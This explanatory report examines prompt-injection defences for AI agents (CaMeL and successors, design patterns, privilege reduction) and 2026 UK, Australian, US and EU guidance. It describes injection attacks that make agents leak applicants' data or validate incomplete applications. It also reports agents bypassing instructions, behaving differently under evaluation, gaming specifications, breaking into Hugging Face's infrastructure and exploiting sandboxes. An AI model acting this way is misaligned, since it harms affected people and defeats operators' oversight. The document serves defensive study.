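| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but it more than halved the number of tasks that the two better models completed. Similarly, another rerun, in *SecureClaw* (2026), had no successful attacks and 29 of the 97 tasks completed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a much higher early figure from the CaMeL researchers themselves, 67% of tasks. Differences in models and set-up probably explain much of the gap. A user who was present could also have helped complete some of the tasks that CaMeL blocked, so the 38% figure is a better guide to an agent that works unattended.

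Those attacks used fixed wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against software that kept rewriting its attacks. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack let 28% of the rewritten ones through. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Rewording doesn't help against it in the same way, because its policies depend on where a value came from and not on how the text reads. But CaMeL also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

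CaMeL also costs more to run. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, CaMeL added $5.40 in model fees, or about 32 cents a task. Using a smaller model for the reader would avoid some of the expense, and is possible because the reader's task is simpler than the planner's. The council could run the reader on its own servers, which would also keep residents' letters away from the planner's provider.

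### Why CaMeL fails ordinary tasks

Most failures happen because the planner must commit to a program before seeing any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent often learns it needs another step only after seeing a tool's result. An ordinary agent can add the step, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program.

Stronger models write better programs. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no security policies, so these figures don't include any losses from policies blocking tasks.

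The same two models had less to gain from CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues built for teams of agents, because attacks without any defence succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. A council with a current model would therefore see little benefit on such a benchmark. The better reason to use CaMeL is that attackers who adapt still occasionally succeed against the best models, and the council can't predict which letter will work.

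Vague requests are hard for CaMeL to plan and also make ordinary agents easier to attack. In Ma and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, such as by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. When the user named the action, the rate fell to 63.9% or 43.3%, depending on how much else the request left open. A planning officer should therefore ask the assistant to check an application for the required drawings rather than to "deal with" it.

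### Four successors

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on each of three agents. One had access to a database of job applicants, another could send messages, and the third coordinated them. The coordinator put a summary from the database into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction hidden in the database then caused the messaging agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and hides the data from the receiving planner. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against it.

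CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a program before it runs. The council could require an officer's approval before any call to the validation function. If the checker finds a path through the program that skips this approval, it reports the path to the planner, which tries to repair the program before the agent calls any tools.

Kairos gives up some certainty to complete more tasks. When its policy can't determine whether an action is safe, it holds the action back while the agent continues working on a copy. A separate model uses the later steps as evidence to decide whether the action is safe before anything becomes irreversible. With GPT-4.1, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.7% of the time and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. But an attacker can try to mislead this second model too, and attacks rewritten to beat Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time in a test with a weaker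 agent.

*CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) takes the opposite approach, with a stricter and simpler rule for small models. An agent can change something only if the user's request states every detail that determines who or what the change affects. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and the system completed about as many tasks under attack as CaMeL while using 18% of the tokens. It would presumably refuse the request about Bob, though, because the user never typed his address.

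### Six design patterns

Some of CaMeL's designers also worked on *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), a broader guide for developers. The guide argues that a general-purpose agent built on current models is unlikely to be reliably secure, but that developers can secure an agent with a narrower job if untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action once the agent has read it. It describes six ways to meet that condition.

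| Pattern | What it forbids | What it costs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model can't see tool results or go beyond a fixed list of actions | It can't handle requests the developers didn't foresee | A user can trigger any action on the list |
| Plan then execute | Untrusted text can't add actions to the plan | The agent can't change course after seeing a result | False details inside a planned action, such as an email's text |
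| Map-reduce | One document can't affect how the model reads another | The task must split into separate documents and simple answers | A document can misrepresent itself |
| Dual model | The model with tools can't read untrusted text | The planner works without seeing the content | False values, such as a swapped address |
| Code then execute | Untrusted text can't change the program | The planner must foresee every branch | False values, unless policies catch them |
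| Context minimisation | The user's wording can't affect the final answer | The answer may miss details in the question | The user can still distort the search |

CaMeL is an example of code then execute, with tags and policies added.

One of the guide's case studies is a furniture shop's customer service chatbot, which mostly reads the shop's own documents. The main risk comes from the customer, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an action selector or context minimisation. Either would suit the part of the planning assistant that uses the council's published policies to answer general questions.

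Applications are more like the guide's example of CV screening, in which a separate model reads each CV and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience. A candidate can still exaggerate but can't lower a rival's rating. The council's reader could answer a fixed list of questions about each application, such as whether it includes a site plan and how high the extension is. Ordinary software would then compare the answers with the validation checklist. A sentence hidden in a design statement could produce a wrong answer about that application but couldn't affect any other.

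### Matching privileges to the author of the text

David C also passes on a simple rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Provision 2.6 of the UK Code limits a system to the permissions its function needs, whereas this rule reduces them further as the model reads. The council could apply it like this:

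| Text the assistant has read | What it may still do |
|---|---|
| A planning officer's request | Search all planning files and record a validation |
| A logged-in resident's question | Search the public register and show that resident's own applications |
| An applicant's design statement | Search the public register and report on that application |
| A letter from an unknown objector | Search the public register |

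When the assistant reads text from two people, it should keep only the privileges they both have. If a resident asks about a neighbour's objection, the software shouldn't include the resident's phone number in the same model call, because the neighbour has no right to see it. Otherwise, instructions in the objection could make the model leak the number through its answer, as the email did in EchoLeak.

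Under this rule, the assistant can't validate an application whose documents it has just read, even if an officer asks it to. It can report what it found, and the officer can record the validation. The council loses a little automation, but the consultant's hidden line can no longer make the assistant validate an application.

The reduction has to last as long as the text can influence the model. Hempel and colleagues require anything the agent saves to inherit the trust level of everything it has read up to that point. If the assistant writes itself a note after reading an objector's letter, then in next week's session it should trust the note no more than the letter.

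Removing every tool would make many agents useless. *Read the web, lose the shell* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a milder restriction at Workloft, a company that runs AI agents. Its agents can no longer run a few dangerous commands once they have read something from the open web. In a replay of past sessions, the software blocked 31 of 32 simulated attacks and none of 50 genuine actions, although the company had tuned its rules on the same records. About 72% of the agents' real actions came after they had read something untrusted, so a stricter rule would have interrupted most of their work.

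### Writing the policies

CaMeL is only as effective as its policies, and the council would need one for every tool. Each policy has to be strict enough to stop attacks without blocking legitimate work. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he is nervous about any scheme that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Tallam and Miller expect rules to become duplicated and inconsistent in large organisations with hundreds of tools.

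The council should have a person write and test the rules, rather than the agent's own model. Nakayama tested three defences in which the model writes the rules, using 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Attacks got through on 14 models with one defence, 13 with another and 11 with the third. Larger models may do better.

Good policies can also fail if the interpreter loses track of where information came from. Suppose a program sends an applicant one of two standard letters, depending on an officer's confidential note. Neither letter quotes the note, but the applicant can tell what was in it from which letter arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags that follow only the data miss this kind of leak. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter misses some cases of this leak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a mathematical model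 for proving how far a change in an agent's inputs can affect its outputs, which could help developers find such gaps.

### Approval fatigue

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, a person usually has to decide. Someone who gets constant requests for approval may start agreeing to all of them. Careful people also make mistakes, and Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even an alert user may miss data hidden in invisible characters.

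The council should therefore rarely ask for approval. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels: no approval for reading open data, a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and strong checks for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. The assistant could then search the register freely, while validations and emails to applicants would need an officer's approval.

The request should also list the required drawings, with a link to each one the reader has marked as found, so that the officer can easily notice if one is missing. An "approve" button alone makes it easy to approve without checking. Even with the list, an officer who has approved fifty correct validations may not look closely at the next. The council could measure how often this happens by adding a few deliberately incomplete applications to the queue.

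### False text that triggers no action

A hidden sentence in a design statement might get the reader to report falsely that the extension casts no shadow on the neighbouring garden. The assistant has called no forbidden tool and sent nothing to the wrong person, so no policy applies, but the officer may recommend approval because of the false report. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* states that, with a fixed plan, an injection cannot add a tool call and can "only make an answer wrong", but that may be all an attacker wants when the answer informs a planning decision.

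McCauley and colleagues found that models are also bad at resisting such instructions. Hempel and colleagues' threat model excludes harm caused by an agent's answers. Tallam and Miller recommend scanning answers for suspicious text before anyone sees them, but scanning can't determine whether a plausible statement about shadows is true.

Showing the source of each statement helps more, because the officer can compare the summary with the original. It works less well for omissions, because if the reader leaves out a neighbour's complaint about drainage, the officer has no statement to check. In contested cases, officers still need to read the objections themselves.

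### Whoever writes the system prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL treats the user's request and the system prompt as trusted. Its planner also relies on tool descriptions. A contractor who rewrites the council's system prompt, or a supplier who changes a tool description after approval, can therefore get the planner to write a harmful program. The interpreter will run that program unless a policy forbids one of its actions.

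Policies can still protect the council if it stores them separately from the prompt and puts different people in charge of them, but they cannot protect it from a contractor who can edit both.

CaMeL doesn't protect a provider against a hostile operator, because the operator writes the prompt, chooses the tools and sets the policies. It also doesn't stop users from jailbreaking the model. If a resident persuades the planning assistant to explain how to make a weapon, the assistant doesn't need to use any tools, and the request comes from the person whose instructions CaMeL is built to follow.

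## The 2026 government guidance on AI agents

CaMeL was designed to stop outsiders from misleading an agent, but an agent can also disregard its instructions when nobody has attacked it. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies warned organisations about both dangers in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote the document with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the US and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

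### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then alters contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | A support agent relies on permission checks made at start-up, so a compromised component can reach customers' accounts |
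| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways its designers didn't intend, with or without an attacker | An update agent deletes firewall logs |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents pass on false results, and one picks a malicious tool that sends back harmful instructions |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an outcome | Several agents approve a wrong payment, and their separate logs don't show why |

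The categories overlap. The agencies call the procurement case a confused deputy, but the firewall case also fits that description. They discuss prompt injection under behaviour and again under structural risks, where it takes the form of tools that send instructions to the model. If a council gave each category to a different team, no team might take responsibility for injection.

### Low-risk tasks only

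The agencies say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise that, before automating a repetitive task, an organisation should consider whether it could drop the task altogether.

In its own blog post, the NCSC says even more bluntly that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain it. That line is not in the joint document, but Greenberg quotes it from the post in a report for the news site DIGIT.

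One objection to this advice is that organisations already go further. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the advice appeared while businesses were racing to build agents into their work. The agencies begin by observing that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. Australia's separate guidance for its own departments is more optimistic. According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, it suggests that agents could improve public services, particularly high-volume administration, which would include checking planning applications.

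The joint document is also inconsistent, since its introduction limits agents to low-risk tasks but its conclusion recommends beginning with such tasks and deploying agents incrementally. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise advised starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), issued in July and modified in September, still has the stricter wording, including the word "only".

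The advice makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent limit. The agencies recommend requiring several agents and a human to agree on high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if agents never took them. They don't define "low-risk", but they recommend classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. By those criteria, the planning assistant could search the public register on its own, but an officer should record validations because they affect an applicant's legal position.

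### The update agent and the firewall logs

In the agencies' behaviour scenario, an organisation uses an agent to install security patches and gives it broad write access to the files on company devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and, in passing, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow it to delete the logs no matter who asks.

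Some of the controls the agencies recommend would have worked much better than others in this case. A filter for malicious text would probably have let the request through, because it reads like routine maintenance. An instruction hierarchy would have helped only if the operator's prompt had included a rule about logs, because otherwise the request would not have conflicted with any instruction. Even then, the model would have had to treat "cleaning up" as deleting.

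Checking the caller's identity against a list of authorised users would have stopped this insider, but not a malicious member of the IT group. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it. That works if the approver is someone other than the requester, a condition the agencies don't mention.

The most reliable control is to deny the agent write access to the logs, which the agencies recommend in their advice on isolation. An agent that installs patches doesn't need to change firewall records. Without write access, it can't delete them, however the insider words the request and even if the instruction comes from a hidden line in an email. The planning assistant likewise should never be able to edit the record of its own tool calls.

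The NCSC's David C distrusts deny lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can avoid by rewording. The agencies recommend a different kind of deny list, which they mention alongside "API-level safety policies" as a hard constraint on what an agent can do. In the scenario, a list that blocks changes to the log folder would work whatever words the insider chose.

Lists of forbidden actions can have gaps too. An agent that can run any command could empty a log file without deleting it, or change a setting so that the firewall stops recording. An allow list of the few folders the agent may change is therefore safer, if someone keeps it up to date. The agencies warn that incomplete or outdated allow lists can let agents reach resources they were not meant to access.

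### Prompts, filters and signatures

The agencies recommend that the prompt set out a clear instruction hierarchy, so that the agent's behaviour reflects the intended priorities. They also say agents should consider how far to trust each source of data. How well this works depends on the model's training, and the agencies don't discuss how an operator should measure it.

The guidance lists input checks such as sanitising inputs, filtering for prompt injection and confirming that the system has understood what the user wants, but it claims only that such controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. The tests by Nasr and colleagues support this limited claim.

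The agencies also advise operators to state an agent's objectives narrowly, with explicit "do-not-do" rules, and to set guardrails "that agents cannot override". Only other software can enforce such guardrails, because a model can disregard anything in its prompt. The council could write "do not validate incomplete applications" in the system prompt, but the validation function should also reject any application without the required drawings.

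Some of the most useful advice for protecting system-level instructions is in the part on privileges, where the agencies recommend cryptographic signatures for authorised instructions and integrity checks on an agent's task definitions and constraints. For example, the planning assistant's software could load a system prompt only if two named officers had signed that exact version. The software would then reject a prompt edited by a contractor acting alone. It would also reject one edited by an intruder who could write to the prompt database, as CodeWall's agent could at McKinsey, unless the intruder had also stolen the signing keys. A signature wouldn't stop a hidden line in an application from overriding a correctly signed prompt.

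The agencies also warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a supplier can win business with flattering wording, even if the description hides no command. They recommend a standard description format that avoids persuasive language. The council could rewrite its suppliers' descriptions in plain words, which would also remove any instructions the suppliers had added.

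The guidance also suggests using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. This may catch mistakes, but an attack that misleads the first agent may also mislead the second.

### More than a hundred recommendations

The agencies group their advice by whether an organisation is designing, developing, deploying or operating an agent, and note which readers each group is for. The document has more than 100 unranked recommendations, not counting an appendix of prerequisites. The same list includes limiting an agent's privileges, which any council can do, and requiring agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, which few could manage.

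An operator that rents its model also cannot follow some of the advice. For example, the agencies recommend monitoring an agent's internal reasoning, but the council can monitor only what its provider chooses to reveal.

The firewall case suggests a reasonable order for adding safeguards. The council should first remove permissions the assistant doesn't need, because that limits the damage from an attack, a mistake or a badly written prompt. It should then require an officer's approval for any remaining actions that are hard to reverse, and keep logs that the assistant can't change. Filters and careful wording are worth adding after that, since they reduce failures but can't be relied on to prevent a serious one.

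### Agents that bypass instructions without an attacker

In a short passage on how the technology is changing, the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations and "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives". They cite no study or incident for this. This failure differs from prompt injection because the agent breaks a rule to reach its goal, without any hostile text telling it to.

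In a related failure, specification gaming, an agent can follow its instructions and still defeat their purpose. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates to avoid restarts. If its operator never mentioned updates, the agent has broken no rule. It has also disobeyed an instruction if the system prompt required it to keep the software patched.

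A real case followed in August. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an ABC News report that an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant's user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't undo it. The directorate treats this as an example of the unintended behaviour described in the May document. The account doesn't include the assistant's instructions, so the assistant may have exploited a gap in them without breaking any. The gym's software was also at fault for letting one customer's assistant remove another customer.

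Something similar could happen at the council if a manager added a target to the system prompt that the assistant should deal with every application within a day, and the assistant started validating incomplete ones to meet it. A filter would find no malicious text, and the prompt's fingerprint would match the approved version. CaMeL's tags wouldn't help much either, because the goal came from a trusted source. But a validation function that rejects incomplete applications would stop the assistant, for the same reason it would stop the consultant's hidden line.

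Testing is less reassuring if agents can behave differently when they are being tested. The agencies recommend varying the conditions and timing of tests, and comparing what an agent says it will do with what it does. The council could also have an officer review a random sample of live validations each month, with no sign to the assistant of which ones would be reviewed.

### The summer's incidents and the NCSC's August advice

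During the summer of 2026, several AI models took unauthorised actions, some of which affected outside organisations. OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during a test. An OpenAI incident also affected Services Australia, which delivers the country's welfare payments, and led to a government review. These events made the May warning look much less speculative. They also shifted official attention from attacks on agents towards the harm agents might do to outsiders.

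The NCSC responded on 20 August with a blog post of interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy a system needs, then work out what could go wrong with the agent's prompts, tools and networks, and with the services it can reach. The NCSC also advises against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework, because these can be bypassed.

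This advice treats prompts both as something to examine for weaknesses and as a control. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency recommends "carefully designed prompts", and ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* also lists careful prompting as a measure. Relying on prompts is sensible as long as they aren't the only safeguard. A clear prompt should reduce misunderstandings like the one at the gym, but it can't contain an agent that disregards it.

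The NCSC recommends containing agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. DIGIT describes a four-level scale for network access. At the lowest level the agent can connect to anything, and at the highest it has no outside connection and uses a locally hosted model. A second scale covers computing, from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware.

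The council couldn't reach the top network level while it used a commercial provider, because each request leaves the council's network. If it moved to a local model, it would lose the provider's monitoring and probably some resistance to prompt injection. A better compromise might be to block every connection except those to the provider and the planning register.

The NCSC also warns that an agent might find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox itself, which ordinary software doesn't try to do. This risk is a reason to have more than one layer of controls and a way to stop the agent immediately, including by cutting its connection to the model.

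### Controls in the harness

In September the Australian Signals Directorate addressed the software around the model, called the harness. Its July update had described the harness as the layer that handles planning, tool use, output checks and coordination between agents. The planning assistant's harness is the council's own software around the model.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announces guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the directorate urges controls in the harness. The iTnews headline goes further than David C, who wrote only that a complete fix may never be possible, but the guidance itself may be less firm than the headline.

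Either way, an organisation that buys a finished agent should ask about the harness as well as the model, since two products built on the same model can differ greatly in what an attacker can achieve through an injection. An operator can use the harness to block a tool call, compare a tool description with the approved version or ask an officer to approve an action. Mistakes in the harness can also give a supplier's text too much authority.

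### Responding to an incident

In October, the US standards institute, NIST, released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with CISA and the NSA. It sets out ten voluntary practices. The title refers to "super intelligence", but the document's definition of an SI agent matches what other agencies call an AI agent, a generative model with software that lets it use tools.

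Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the guidance the federal government's most detailed on securing sandboxes for model tests. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the guidance emphasises unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

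The 2026 guidance's main contribution on instructions is to define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, including implicit ones. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An assistant that validates incomplete applications to meet a target could therefore cause a control incident. If it obeys an instruction that a consultant hid in a document, that is a security incident but not a control incident, and it calls for a different remedy, such as tracing the document and checking others from the same source.

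An investigator can't tell the two apart without knowing what the model received. This strengthens David C's case for logging full inputs, despite the loss of privacy. The table applies the ten practices, grouped into their five stages, to the incomplete validations.

| Stage | The practices | What the council might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place and get staff ready | Build a switch that turns off validations, and name the officers who can use it |
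| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors | Raise an alert when a validated application lacks a drawing, and run the alert outside the assistant's reach |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence, and shut down the activity | Turn off validations, then save the prompts, documents and tool calls |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent | Make the validation function reject incomplete applications, and test it |
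| Report | Coordinate with those affected, notify government and share information publicly | Tell the applicants and neighbours, correct the register and publish an account |

The response to an agent that breaks its rules unprompted differs most from the usual response to a bad prompt at the recovery stage. After the unauthorised edit to xAI's prompt in May 2025, restoring the previous version removed the cause. With such an agent, the previous version may be the one it disregarded, so the council would need a stronger limit before turning the function back on.

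### Help for the victims

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the US document leaves victims dangerously exposed. Three of the ten practices concern people outside the organisation, including those affected by an incident. But the practices are voluntary and written for the organisation whose agent caused the harm. A victim who doesn't know that an AI agent was responsible depends on that organisation to come forward.

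After the Services Australia incident, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet carried out the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*. The review covers reporting obligations, criminal offences, how agencies share information during an incident, and what the government should expect of AI developers.

In its response to the gym incident, the directorate also warns online services that agents might find and exploit their weaknesses at speed and scale. It recommends scanning software for vulnerabilities and properly authenticating users. The council needs this advice even if it never deploys an assistant of its own. A resident could ask a personal agent to get her the earliest available appointment with a planning officer, and the agent might cancel someone else's to make room. The booking system should check that whoever cancels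 an appointment is entitled to do so, whether the request comes from a person or an agent.

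## The European Union's binding rules

No law requires a British council to follow the UK Code or the agencies' advice on AI agents. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is binding and carries fines. Article 15 deals with the manipulation of high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 with the manipulation of the most capable general-purpose models. But the EU has postponed Article 15 until at least December 2027, and even then it probably won't apply to a planning assistant.

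### Article 15 and high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. The recruiter's CV-screening model in David C's example would therefore be high-risk. The main duties fall on the "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops the system and puts it into use under their own name. This is usually the operator rather than the company that trained the model.

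The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, operators must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned model components, attacks on confidentiality, model flaws and inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not mention prompts.

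It still fits injected text fairly well. A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV is a third party who wants to alter the system's output. The recruiter's invitation to submit a CV does not authorise the candidate to change how the system scores it.

An altered system prompt is covered if an intruder changed it. An employee who edits the prompt without permission, as at xAI in May 2025, is unauthorised but arguably not a third party. The article's other requirements would be a better basis for covering insiders and mistakes, as they include a general duty to ensure an appropriate level of cyber security and resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies".

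The rule on third parties does not cover an operator who writes a malicious system prompt, because the operator is the one who must comply with the rule. If a recruiter's prompt tells the model to reject older candidates, the recruiter may break other rules, but no third party has attacked the system.

A successful injection would not by itself prove a breach of Article 15. The measures only have to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and they include detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them. This is compatible with David C's view that some injections will always succeed. Article 15 also shares the problem that the UK Code has with the word "withstand", because it sets no maximum attack success rate and only tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike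 and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

### Article 55 and the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission, providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, evaluate the models, report serious incidents and ensure "adequate cybersecurity". The evaluations must include adversarial testing.

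On its own, the requirement for "adequate cybersecurity" seems to cover protecting the model from thieves and intruders, but not from a paying customer who writes a hostile system prompt. The duty to mitigate systemic risk covers that case better, because a safeguard that any jailbreak can defeat does little to reduce the risk.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help providers comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The chapter doesn't limit jailbreaking to what users type, so this promise also covers jailbreaks in a system prompt.

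The promise covers only systemic risks, such as a system prompt that gets a model to help make a biological weapon, and probably one that supports large-scale hacking. It would be hard to apply to the dating-app studio's prompt, and it doesn't cover a consultant who gets one application validated. However, signatories should consider the software that others may foreseeably build their model into, so an injection that could make thousands of agents attack infrastructure would be relevant.

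Before releasing a model, signatories must also send a report on it to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include the system prompt and explain how the model should prioritise different kinds of instructions. For example, xAI would have to give the office Grok's prompt, but the chapter doesn't require xAI to publish it. It is less clear whether the chapter covers an unauthorised edit to the prompt by an employee. Its security measures must address insider threats, but their stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model.

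### Testing and incident reports

Signatories must evaluate their models with methods that are at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Red-teaming is one of the suggested methods. The report to the AI Office must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers draw out its full capabilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine some of the evidence.

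After release, signatories must generally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. This is much more specific than the UK Code, which only recommends independent testers.

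If a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for the initial report depends on the harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, gives these limits, counted from when the signatory learns of the model's involvement:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach | 5 days |
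| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Signatories must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs used and any circumvented safeguards. For an extortion campaign like the one run through Claude Code, that should include the cover story in the configuration file. A provider can only supply this if it still has the inputs, which is difficult when the customer's service retains no data.

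Signatories don't have to report a jailbreak that causes no serious harm. Under the chapter, they should look for patterns in such near misses, but an operator whose own safety rule fails can't expect the AI Office to be told.

### Who signed

Euronews reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, in August 2025. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code restricts innovation. The Commission's list includes no major Chinese provider, although China produces the best open-weight models.

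A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance in another way. The code states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, so this chapter does not cover most companies that build products on those providers' models.

### The position in December 2026

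*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 because the standards meant to explain them were late and many national authorities weren't ready. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For large companies, each fine is the higher of the two amounts, while smaller companies face lower limits.

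| Rules | Apply from | Enforced by | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | February 2025, with additions in December 2026 | AI Office or national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose models, including Article 55 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | AI Office or national authorities | €15 million or 3% |
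| High-risk uses in Annex III, including Article 15 | December 2027 | Mostly national authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including Article 15 | August 2028 | Mostly national authorities | €15 million or 3% |

For general-purpose models, the AI Office can also demand information, test the model and require corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can order a provider to withdraw a model. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers technical talks with providers and keeps its formal powers in reserve.

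This approach drew criticism immediately. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes the Digital SME Alliance, a trade association, which complained that Europe had responded with "silence" to an autonomous AI intrusion days before the powers took effect. Talks may persuade a provider to fix a weakness faster than a fine would, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the talks are working.

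Among finished products, the AI Office supervises systems whose maker also provides the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Grok on X meets both criteria. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warns that this could lead to uneven enforcement.

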